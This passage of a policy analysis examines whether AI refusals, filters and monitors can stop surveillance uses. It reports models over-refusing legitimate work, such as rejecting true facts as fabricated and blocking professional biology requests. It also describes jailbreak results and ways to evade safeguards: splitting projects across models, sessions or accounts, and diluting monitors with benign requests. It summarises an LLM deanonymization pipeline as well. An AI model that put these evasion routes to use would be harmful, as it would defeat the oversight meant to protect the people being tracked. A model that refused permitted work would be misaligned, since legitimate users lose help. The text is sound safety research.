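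The dilemmas did not concern surveillance, and the models erred by following a cautious rule for too long, whereas a model that builds profiles for the agency is not cautious enough. But the study also measured how much a model's response depends on what the operator tells it about the facts. Choi and Kwon added one clause to the operator's instructions for seven of the models. When the clause described the new fact as unverified, the average rate of sticking with the harmful action rose from 25.0 to 44.4 percent, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 17 to 78 percent. Describing the same fact as verified lowered the average slightly, to 22.5 percent.

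The facts in the dilemmas were identical each time, and the models could not independently check them. A government customer that writes the operator's instructions could therefore influence which facts a model accepts, for example by stating that a project has legal approval.

A model that trusts its customers can be misled by dishonest ones, but making it more suspicious would let honest customers down. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the new fact as fabricated or manipulative in 14 of the 21 failures that Choi and Kwon analyzed, even though the study was designed so that the fact was true.

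Choi and Kwon also tested separate guardrails on 24 scenarios about automated operations. In one, a program is writing heavily to a company's file server. Waiting for a person to review it is the safe choice if the program is a scheduled compression job, but disastrous if it is ransomware encrypting the company's files. Three guardrails that read only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices. A model that also read the current state of the system caught all 24 and wrongly blocked none of the 24 correct actions.

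That is strong evidence that context can make a guardrail much better. Choi and Kwon call the result an upper bound because they gave the successful guardrail the information that settled each case. Monitoring software can supply that information on a file server, but for the protest project, a guardrail would have to rely on the agency itself for the facts about purpose and authority.

### Getting context from the customer

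Defenders of refusal training can reasonably reply that AI agents now work for hours at a time and read many files along the way. A model that produces one table has very little information about the project behind it, but an agent that runs the whole protest project might read the order for the phone records, the list of organizers and the template for the finished profiles. Extra material can never make permitted and prohibited exchanges harder to tell apart, because a guardrail could always ignore it. Fable 5's results suggest that a good model would pick up much of what it read.

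A safety-trained model should be able to tell what a project is for when a careless customer hands over all of it without considering what the files reveal. An agency that expects refusals can choose which folders the agent can open and how the instructions describe the work, and it can divide the project so that no agent sees all of it. However, an agent that knows less will usually do worse work, and the agency will need more people to coordinate the pieces, each of whom could object or leak. For a small project like profiling one march, these drawbacks may be minor.

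A model could also ask what the table is for. An honest reporter would explain, and the model could then help with more confidence. But the analyst at the agency could give the same explanation, and then the answer would not help the model tell them apart. The analyst might even give that explanation in good faith, if a supervisor had described the project as a search for a violent group.

Asking users about their purpose may still be worthwhile. Their answers create a record that the provider can later compare with what the customer did, if it ever finds out. Some officials who would carry out a vague instruction might also hesitate to type a false statement. But a provider that relies on this hesitation depends on the honesty of the people it is trying to restrain.

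A more ambitious idea is to train models to refuse illegitimate uses of power, as a conscientious official might. Barak's deeper worry was that a government could have an AI workforce that would never leak, blow the whistle or disobey an illegal order. Models' refusals of direct requests in Hall's tests partly address this worry. If models refuse such requests, a leader who wants them to identify dissidents has to conceal the purpose, which makes repression harder to organize than it would be with fully obedient software.

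Hall gives arguments for and against this kind of training. As models do more work on people's behalf, those without good values could become tools for anyone who wants to abuse them. But a request to help "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe either ordinary administration or repression, depending on context the model does not have. Models that refused everything suspicious would be useless for much legitimate government work, and private companies would be dictating to elected officials which requests were acceptable. Hall thinks both sides are partly right. Models should at least be able to recognize what they are helping to build, while laws, contracts and democratic institutions should determine when they act on that knowledge. Hall also concedes in Free Systems that a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

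Models can also make the opposite mistake and refuse legitimate requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines cases in which models refuse to help people get around rules that are unjust or imposed by an authority without jurisdiction. One of its scenarios involves a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. A model that learned to treat official status as a sign of legitimacy would tend to refuse the journalist and help the censor. Learning to distrust officials instead would lead it to refuse many ordinary requests from public employees.

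Barak has a separate argument for optimism. He concedes that no safety stack is perfect, but writes that "given the 'mass' nature of mass surveillance", it does not need to be. In the numerical example, a guardrail that caught 40 percent of prohibited requests would apparently deny an agency 4,000 of the 10,000 profiles it wanted. That calculation assumes that the guardrail judges each request independently. A mass program would more likely send the same request with different names in it, and the guardrail would then tend to block nearly all of the requests or nearly none. If it blocked them, the agency could revise the request until it passed, then use that version for everyone on its list. A provider that examined the account as a whole could make better use of the volume of requests.

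The remaining option is stronger authorization, which would involve getting information about purpose from someone other than the customer. For a wiretap, a provider could in principle ask for the court order and confirm it with the court. The agency in the protest example would have no order to show, because it bought its phone records from a broker.

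## How filters decide and how well they resist evasion

A provider can add a filter to a trained model and replace the filter when its rules change. The filter can also stop a request that the model would have answered. It reads the same exchange as the model, so the distance bound applies to it too. But the bound is only an upper limit, and filters differ widely in how close they come to it and how easily people can evade them.

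### From a rule to a score

A filter takes an exchange, or as much of it as exists so far, and scores how closely it resembles what the rule prohibits. The provider sets a threshold, and the system blocks or flags any exchange that scores above it.

The usual way to build a filter is to collect thousands of exchanges, label each one as prohibited or permitted, and train a small model to predict the labels. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, explains that this is slow and can be expensive, because a company that changes its rule has to collect new examples and train the filter again. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, instead take a written policy and the text being checked as input, and reason about whether the policy applies. A company can therefore change its rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

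Filters that apply a written policy seem convenient for restricting surveillance, since lawyers have already written the clauses. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a filter received several policies at once and got credit only if it labelled a text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so 46.3 percent of the time, and a similar filter that OpenAI uses internally did so 52.2 percent of the time. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. A filter that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. On two public sets of moderation examples, the larger model scored 82.9 and 79.3 percent on F1, a measure that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. Those sets mostly contain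 material such as hate speech and sexual content, which a reader can usually recognize from the text alone.

OpenAI concedes that filters trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than a filter that reads the written policy. This is probably because the labels settle borderline cases that the policy leaves open, such as whether summarizing old location records counts as "tracking". OpenAI also warns that the policy-reading filter's written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't match the policy. If a clause depends on a word like "intentionally", one invented qualifier could reverse the filter's decision.

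Policy-reading filters are slow and costly to run on everything. OpenAI therefore runs smaller, faster filters first, as it does in its biology and cyber monitoring, and sometimes runs the full check in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI can still intervene afterwards, but by then the analyst in the protest example might already have the table of marchers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic builds its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a "constitution" of rules about prohibited and permitted content, uses models to generate example exchanges from it, and trains the filter on those. In the latest version, a check that needs very little computation scores the protected model's internal activations as it writes. If that score passes a first threshold, a larger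 filter also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Only about 5.5 percent of traffic reached the larger filter, which helped cut computation to about a fortieth of what an earlier design needed.

### Surveillance examples on a classified network

To train a biology filter, a developer can hire scientists to write dangerous questions and similar but harmless ones. It can also pay red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and train the filter on their attacks. Getting tens of thousands of labelled surveillance requests would be harder, particularly for a filter on a classified network, where agencies handle secret material.

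The most useful examples would be real requests from that network, and many of these would name secret targets, databases or programs. Labelers would need security clearances and the agency's permission to read the requests. They would also need facts that the requests leave out, such as why the agency chose these people. The agency could label the requests itself, but the filter would then learn the agency's interpretation of the rule, including its view of the 90 disputed requests.

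A provider could instead generate artificial examples from the published rule, as Anthropic does for weapons. This requires no access to secrets and would probably produce a filter that catches openly abusive requests. It's less clear that the filter would catch an intelligence analyst's actual requests. The model generating the examples would draw on public writing about surveillance, which uses phrases like "identify the protesters", whereas an analyst might refer to the march by an operation number and to each marcher by a device identifier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve even their own filters, which protect a commercial service.

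Testing the filter would also require labelled requests, because a count of the requests it blocked on the classified network would not show which ones it missed.

### Choosing a threshold

A surveillance filter might score requests from 0 to 1. A request to find the home addresses of everyone who criticized a minister might score 0.95, and the analyst's request for a table of marchers might score 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 would block the first request and allow the second. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would block the analyst, but also every reporter and defense lawyer who sent the same words.

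Developers often set a filter's threshold according to the rate of false flags they can accept, and that threshold then determines the catch rate. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a filter would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They later ran the finished system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it affect users, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. That figure includes correct flags, so the false-flag rate was at most about 0.05 percent. An earlier generation of the system had refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

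Anthropic was more cautious when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, the company went further and blocked almost every question. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it then rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, created new training data and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85 percent, but the filter still stops professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

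A provider can start with a very strict filter and remove many of the false flags later. Starting strict was tolerable for biology partly because Anthropic sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of refusing them. That model is less capable in biology, so it would be less useful to someone developing a weapon.

The same arrangement would do little against the protest project, because a less capable model can also extract names, dates and places from two hundred posts. To stop the project, a provider would have to refuse the request. Users whose requests were wrongly flagged would then get no answer, rather than a worse one.

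### When prohibited requests are rare

When prohibited requests are rare, a filter can have a high catch rate and a low false-flag rate and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. If a service receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is prohibited surveillance, then 1,000 requests are prohibited and 9,999,000 are permitted. A filter with a 95 percent catch rate flags 950 of the prohibited requests. If its false-flag rate is 1 percent, it also flags 99,990 permitted ones, so under 1 percent of its flags are correct.

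In general, if b is the share of requests that are prohibited, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

The table below applies this formula to the same 10 million requests, with the catch rate fixed at 95 percent.

| False-flag rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
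| 0.1% | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 950 | 100 | 90% |

Improving the catch rate barely helps, because a filter that caught every prohibited request would add only 50 correct flags, and the 99,990 false flags in the first row would remain. The false-flag rate matters far more because permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 9,999 to 1.

Anthropic's weapons filter is a useful comparison because it is among the most precise that any developer has described publicly. If a surveillance filter flagged 0.05 percent of these 10 million requests, it would flag 5,000. Only 1,000 requests are prohibited, so at least four out of five flags would be wrong even if the filter caught every prohibited request.

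The harm from false flags depends on what the provider does with a flag. If the system blocks every flagged request, a 1 percent false-flag rate means it refuses about 100,000 legitimate requests. If employees first review each flag for five minutes, they need about 8,400 hours. They may still be unable to resolve the hard cases, since they would be reading the same text as the filter. A provider can also add up an account's flags before acting on them, which makes a single false flag less harmful.

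The rarity of prohibited requests is mainly a problem for a filter that covers every customer, and the assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 would be much too low for some customers. In the earlier example, 100 of an agency's 1,000 requests were prohibited by OpenAI's standard. With the same 95 percent catch rate and 1 percent false-flag rate, a filter on that account would produce 95 correct flags and 9 false ones, so 91 percent of its flags would be correct.

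For the agency's account, the harder problem is reaching those rates. A filter that catches 95 percent of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones requires a total variation distance of at least 94 points between the two groups. In the invented figures that illustrate the bound, the distance was 30 points, and a filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of permitted requests caught only 10 percent of prohibited ones. Applied to the agency's account, that filter would catch 10 of the 100 prohibited requests, miss the other 90, and wrongly flag 9 permitted ones.

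A provider could reasonably use a stricter threshold for customers who are more likely to send prohibited requests. OpenAI does something like this within the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. For surveillance, this approach would give an intelligence agency a more restrictive model than a student gets, and an agency that wanted the model for intelligence analysis would have little reason to buy it.

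### The lawful work a filter would block

A bank that suspects fraud may match a customer's name to phones, addresses and locations to see whether someone used the same card in two cities within an hour. Journalists work out who was at a march, or trace an official's travel from photographs. Relatives and volunteers searching for a missing person go through that person's posts, list the person's friends and try to find out where the missing person's phone was last switched on. Human rights investigators identify police officers from videos of beatings.

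These people all collect information about individuals, often without consent, and match it across sources, so their requests would look much like the agency's. A filter strict enough to block the analyst's table would probably block much of this work too.

The burden would be heavier for some users than for others. A bank could negotiate an exemption, and its fraud team could use other software in the meantime. A family looking for a missing teenager has nobody at the provider to call, and a day's delay could matter a great deal. Journalists investigating a government might be reluctant to explain their project to a company that also sells to that government. Vetting customers would therefore tend to help established institutions, including the agency, more than the people trying to hold them to account.

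Anthropic had to make a similar judgment for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. It sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It lists "identifying systems, networks, or people" from open sources as low-risk dual use. It expects to allow many such requests, but blocks a large fraction of them as part of its safety margin. The filters do not cover web scraping, the automated collection of material from websites.

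That classification makes sense for a filter against hacking, where finding out who works at a company is only an early step towards a break-in. In the protest project, identifying people is the goal, so a surveillance filter would have to treat such requests as higher risk. Anthropic, for example, plans to block requests it classes as high-risk dual use until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It writes that legitimate and harmful work in this category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A security firm can show a contract in which a client agrees to a test break-in, but a reporter or a worried parent usually has no comparable document.

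### How well filters resist deliberate evasion

The rates given so far apply to people who write their requests without thinking about the filter. Some people will try to get past it, and several groups have measured how hard that is. Their methods differ, and *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, says that even in biology there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

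The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had examined, but that some systems had become much harder to break. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another system released six months later. AISI attributes the improvement to added layers of protection and faster repair of known weaknesses. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak, as differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

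Attackers improved too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

Anthropic had better results with the weapons filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. No single attack got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. No attack in the paid testing program had done so against an earlier version either, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

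In July 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 attacks on four models from different companies, which allows a direct comparison (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The testers assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and experts guided the construction of the other 500. None worked as a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is why the $14,000 figure mentioned earlier is a minimum. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $278, much closer to the figure for Grok 4.5 than to those for the two strongest models.

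Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, 63 of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert-guided attacks (77 percent of those tried). For Gemini, the numbers were 18 and 231 (46 percent). *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok's weakest field, cyber, at $24. The cost estimates come from the random attacks, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less.

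The main caveat for the two stronger models is that Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The technique AISI announced in February is such an attack, so the two findings are compatible.

A few weeks earlier, Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. An administration official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem. Anthropic replied that the bypass had only exposed routine defensive work, and that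 several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Making a filter harder to evade can also increase false flags. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding than the old one did. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Developers have continued to improve their defenses since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, whose filters also wrongly flag fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

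*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that if time-lock puzzles exist (problems that take at least a set amount of computing time to solve), then for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The model in the proof may behave in contrived ways, so the result doesn't show that filters on commercial models must fail.

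The best filters in these fields now stop casual users, and skilled users must spend substantial time and money to get past them. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly told Nolan in late 2025 that determined jailbreakers would succeed but that filters were still useful against less determined people.

A government agency can put as much effort as it chooses into evading a filter, and it can easily afford $14,000. But an agency with a contract has reasons not to use jailbreaks, which would leave evidence of bad faith in the provider's logs and could lead the provider to cut off the agency's access. It would be safer for an analyst to ask in ordinary words and see whether the filter blocks the request.

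### Why these gains may not carry over to surveillance

Protection in one field does not necessarily extend to another. AISI found that the same model could take an expert much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests, partly because some protective layers look for only one type of harm. Timm and colleagues found similar unevenness between Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to zero, but the numbers in the other four fields stayed about the same or rose. They chose their fields partly because developers had worked hardest on biological weapons and hacking, and they infer that a model with weak protections in those fields is probably weak elsewhere too. But strong protections in those fields do not imply strong protections elsewhere, so Fable 5's strong results on weapons give little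 indication of how a surveillance filter would perform.

AISI also suggests that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with fewer benign uses. If so, weapons chemistry would be easier to defend against than surveillance, which consists largely of ordinary office tasks.

Success is also harder to recognize in a jailbreak test for surveillance. Cunningham and colleagues used models to check how many of the important details an answer contained compared with an unprotected model's answer. This works for weapons questions because more detail makes an answer more dangerous. If the answer were a table of marchers, a grader could measure its quality but could not tell whether it was prohibited.

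Evading a filter can also make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. Someone developing a weapon may therefore get a worse answer even after a successful jailbreak. The agency would seldom need a jailbreak. ChatGPT gave substantive help with most of the plain surveillance requests in Hussain and Vincent's tests, and a request for a table of public posts is milder than many of those.

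The best counterargument is that developers have not yet tried as hard to block surveillance as they have to block other misuse. AISI attributes the strength of a model's protections mostly to the effort and money its developer invests. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch, but none of the large tests of jailbreak resistance includes surveillance. With comparable effort, a developer could probably build a filter that recognizes openly abusive surveillance requests and is hard to fool by rewording them. Such a filter would be worth having because it would remove the easiest way to use a model against dissidents.

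Filters should do better still where surveillance overlaps with hacking. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters already aim to block the development of spyware and stalkerware, which secretly monitor someone's device, and the abuse of systems that phone networks use for lawful wiretaps. In these cases the code is good evidence of its purpose and has few harmless uses. An agency that wanted Fable 5's help to break into the marchers' phones would face some of the strongest filters available, so it would have one more reason to buy the location records instead.

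## Prohibited systems built from permitted requests

A usage policy may prohibit surveillance profiles while permitting every request used to build them. An agency that buys location records instead of breaking into phones is left mostly with the office work of turning posts, videos and phone records into profiles, and it can give a model that work one task at a time.

### The protest project as six tasks

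The table sets each task in the project beside a lawful product that sends a model much the same request.

| Task | In the protest project | In an ordinary product |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | Posts about the march in other languages | Hotel reviews on a travel site |
| Transcribe | Speeches in videos of the march | Captions for recorded lectures |
| Extract names and places | Who was where on June 14 | A searchable index of a newspaper's archive |
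| Match records | Names from the posts with phones on the route | A hospital's search for duplicate patient files |
| Summarize | A page on each marcher | Notes that brief a salesperson before a call |
| Rank | Marchers in order of influence | Marketing software that looks for popular accounts to sponsor |

A filter that blocked any of these tasks outright would also block the product listed beside it. The two uses are harder to tell apart in some rows than in others. A request to translate a post is the same whoever sends it. A ranking request can reveal more, because someone has to state what the ranking is for, and a model might well refuse to sort people by how likely they are to organize another protest.

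Matching may not involve a model, since ordinary database software can join two tables. Location data is also easy to match. A study of mobile phone records found that four records of where a person was and when were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in the data.

People running prohibited projects do use models for this kind of chore. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a banned network that used invented personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. Its members had ChatGPT extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets, tasks that any marketing department might also request. They also carelessly had ChatGPT polish internal reports that discussed the operation's security. The network ran an influence campaign, but an agency's analysts could make the same mistake.

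### Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking each part of a system does not establish that the whole is safe. The proof uses capabilities, which are things someone can do or has obtained, and rules stating which capabilities together yield another. For any set of capabilities A, cl(A) is everything a person who starts with A can reach by applying the rules. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

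Take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, but their union is not. In the protest project, u₁ could be a table of who posted from which street corner and when, and u₂ could be a record of where each phone went that day and where it is overnight. Then f could be a list of the marchers' home addresses.

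Spera works for a software company and has a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations, so claims about the method call for caution. The proof is easy to verify, and Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. The paper also reports that, of 900 recorded runs of AI systems using several tools, 42.6 percent included a step that needed two or more earlier results at once, so the condition for the proof seems to be common in practice.

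If a set of capabilities is safe, every part of it is safe too, because a person with more capabilities can still reach everything they could reach with fewer. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves that the same relation holds, only in this direction, for the skills that developers add to AI agents. A provider that finds one prohibited step therefore knows that the project is prohibited, but finding only permitted steps does not show that the project is permitted.

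Checking every pair of steps would not solve this. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) tested sets of three updates to the components of AI agents. It found cases where the agent stayed safe with no updates, with each update alone and with each pair, but became unsafe with all three.

Privacy research is closer to surveillance, because the harm it studies is someone learning a fact about a person. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes how individually harmless answers from several agents can together reveal someone's identity or health. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that a chain of agents can leak substantial private information even if every agent stays within its own privacy limit.

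The theory suggests a defense in which experts identify the smallest dangerous combinations in advance and software quickly checks everything a customer has obtained against them. But in Spera's model, f is forbidden to everyone, whereas a reporter may lawfully compile a list that a usage policy forbids the agency to compile.

### Splitting a task across models and sessions

David Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no refusal mechanism could guarantee safety, because a user can build some harmful results from harmless answers. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt extended this idea to tasks divided among different models, and tested it. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A capable model with strong guardrails can do the difficult part, and a weaker model that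 seldom refuses can do the rest.

One of their tests used 300 programming tasks that called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Alone, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded because it refused, and the weaker Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3 percent of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. Splitting each task but giving both parts to the same model barely helped either one, so the gain came from combining them. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, and adding Opus roughly doubled that.

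All these models are now old, and Jones and colleagues relied on GPT-4 to judge the code. The more lasting point is that Opus only answered ordinary programming questions. Its guardrails worked as designed, and the outcome would have been the same even if it had refused every harmful request.

The protest project would be easier to divide than these programming tasks because most of its steps already look harmless. An analyst would need a less guarded model only for a step that revealed the purpose, such as a politically worded ranking. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) reports a real case of such division. Accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to analyze documents, write sales pitches and debug code for tools that monitor social media. The tools ran on other developers' models. OpenAI could ban the accounts, but its guardrails had no effect on what the finished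 tools did.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) later tested newer models in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly. When a weak model divided each question into harmless-looking ones, sent those to GPT-5 and combined the answers, the share of correct answers was 50.6 percent. The same procedure gave worse results on questions that the strong model did not refuse, so dividing a task helps mainly when a direct request would fail.

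Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested two harmful projects on nine models and varied how they delivered the pieces of each project. They counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the project's components. Attempts succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when one prompt contained all the pieces, 26 percent when the pieces came one at a time in one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each piece went to a new session. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were not meaningfully more vulnerable to the divided version.

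Models refused more often when they had access to more of the project. This suggests that a monitor with access to the whole project might help, at least where the finished product is plainly harmful.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Some of the marchers will have posted under pseudonyms. Identifying them used to take an investigator hours per person, which protected most people because nobody would spend that long on them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this work language models can now do.

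To check their results, they needed accounts whose owners they already knew. They found people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. They also split Reddit users' histories in two, by community or by date, and tried to rejoin the halves.

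The method has four steps. A model summarizes what someone's posts reveal about them, such as their job, city and interests. A search program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and finds the closest candidates. A model then compares those candidates and picks the most likely match, or none. Finally, the system estimates its confidence in each match, so that the user can discard the doubtful ones.

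When set so that 99 percent of its proposed matches were correct, the method linked 45.1 percent of the LinkedIn profiles to the right account. Search alone linked 4.4 percent, and an older technique without language models linked 0.1 percent. The method also rejoined about a third of the Reddit histories that the researchers had split by date, but it linked just 2.8 percent of people who had discussed only films. People who had mentioned more films in both halves were easier to find.

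In another test, the researchers gave an AI agent a description of each of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 of them, and about 90 percent of the names it proposed were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an agency could try to identify a thousand pseudonymous marchers for a few thousand dollars.

Those success rates would probably be lower for people who are trying to hide, since everyone in the LinkedIn test had once made the connection public. Lermen and colleagues think the rate of wrong matches should change less, because a system can be set to return no match when the evidence is weak.

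The researchers did not set out to test guardrails, but a model refused some of their requests in the Reddit experiment. When preparing data on users whose histories they had divided by date, they had to drop 83 users because the model refused to summarize comments with inappropriate content. They do not mention any refusals in that experiment over the purpose of the summaries. Guardrails may have had more effect in a test on interviews with 33 scientists, where the agent correctly identified nine, named two others wrongly, and refused or gave no answer for the remaining 22. The researchers do not separate refusals from failures to find anyone.

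Most of these steps closely resemble permitted work. Recruiters extract skills and job histories from text, shopping sites use the same kind of search to find similar items, and search engines estimate which results are most relevant. The comparison step is more distinctive because it determines whether two profiles belong to one person. A filter could learn to recognize this step, but lawful record matching involves the same comparison. Lermen and colleagues suggest that refusals and monitoring might help somewhat, but they are pessimistic about blocking a process made of "seemingly benign summarization, search and ranking tasks".

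Boaz Barak cited this study in his post on Windows on Theory. He wants AI companies to track mass de-anonymization as a risk, as they do biological weapons and hacking, and he argues that AI can scale up oversight as well as surveillance.

### Monitors that read the whole sequence

A provider can use another model to review a whole conversation, or everything a customer has sent, and assess what the requests would produce together.

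In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested this on conversations in which a user splits a harmful project into three to thirteen requests to an AI agent. They set each monitor to flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of the harmful conversations, while the same model caught 96 percent when it read the conversation up to that point. However, a false-flag rate of 10 percent would be far too high for a service with millions of users.

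The monitors were less good at timing their flags. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each conversation between the agent's first harmful commitment and its completion of the goal. Monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first flag within this stretch in only 33 to 50 percent of the harmful conversations. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. An early flag may still stop an attack, but it also suggests that the monitor is reacting to things that harmless users do. For the protest project, it is hard to see where the harmful stretch would begin. The analyst's agent would end by saving a document, not by emailing stolen data to an attacker as the agent does in one of the study's examples.

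Constant monitoring can be fast and use little computing power. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations as the model works. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages in hacking-related work, compared with 72.7 percent for a language model reading the text. It slowed the model's output by only 0.6 percent. The researchers trained the classifier on more than a million labeled passages, and nobody has published a comparable collection for surveillance.

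When a customer starts a new session for each piece, detecting the project requires looking across sessions. Isak and Dressman propose a system called *Magnet*, which starts with a list of harmful projects that experts have broken down into components. After each session, a model checks which components the answers in that session supplied. The system adds them to an inventory for that user and flags the user when the inventory covers enough of any one project. In their test, judging sessions one at a time caught 44.6 percent of the attacks, and pooling them caught 75 percent. About 95 percent of *Magnet*'s flags were correct, but harmful cases made up a much larger share of the test than they would of real traffic.

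An expert could write such a list for the protest project, with entries for a table of names, a set of matched locations and a page on each person. But a newspaper's data team or a bank's fraud department would soon produce everything on the same list. The approach works best for projects whose components have few lawful uses together, and it finds only projects that someone described beforehand.

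An agency might defeat some monitors without trying to. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave a classifier the 30 most suspicious requests from each user's history. This helped the larger of two classifiers distinguish harmful users from harmless ones, raising its score from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mixing in many ordinary requests still increased the number of false alarms considerably. In the study this was a deliberate tactic, but analysts at a large agency send plenty of ordinary requests anyway.

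### When the monitor cannot see the whole project

All of these systems depend on linking the separate requests to one another. *Magnet* identifies a customer by a single user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker will not spread the work over several accounts.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to remove that assumption for hacking. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the worst examples together. About 99 percent of requests pass through with almost no added delay.

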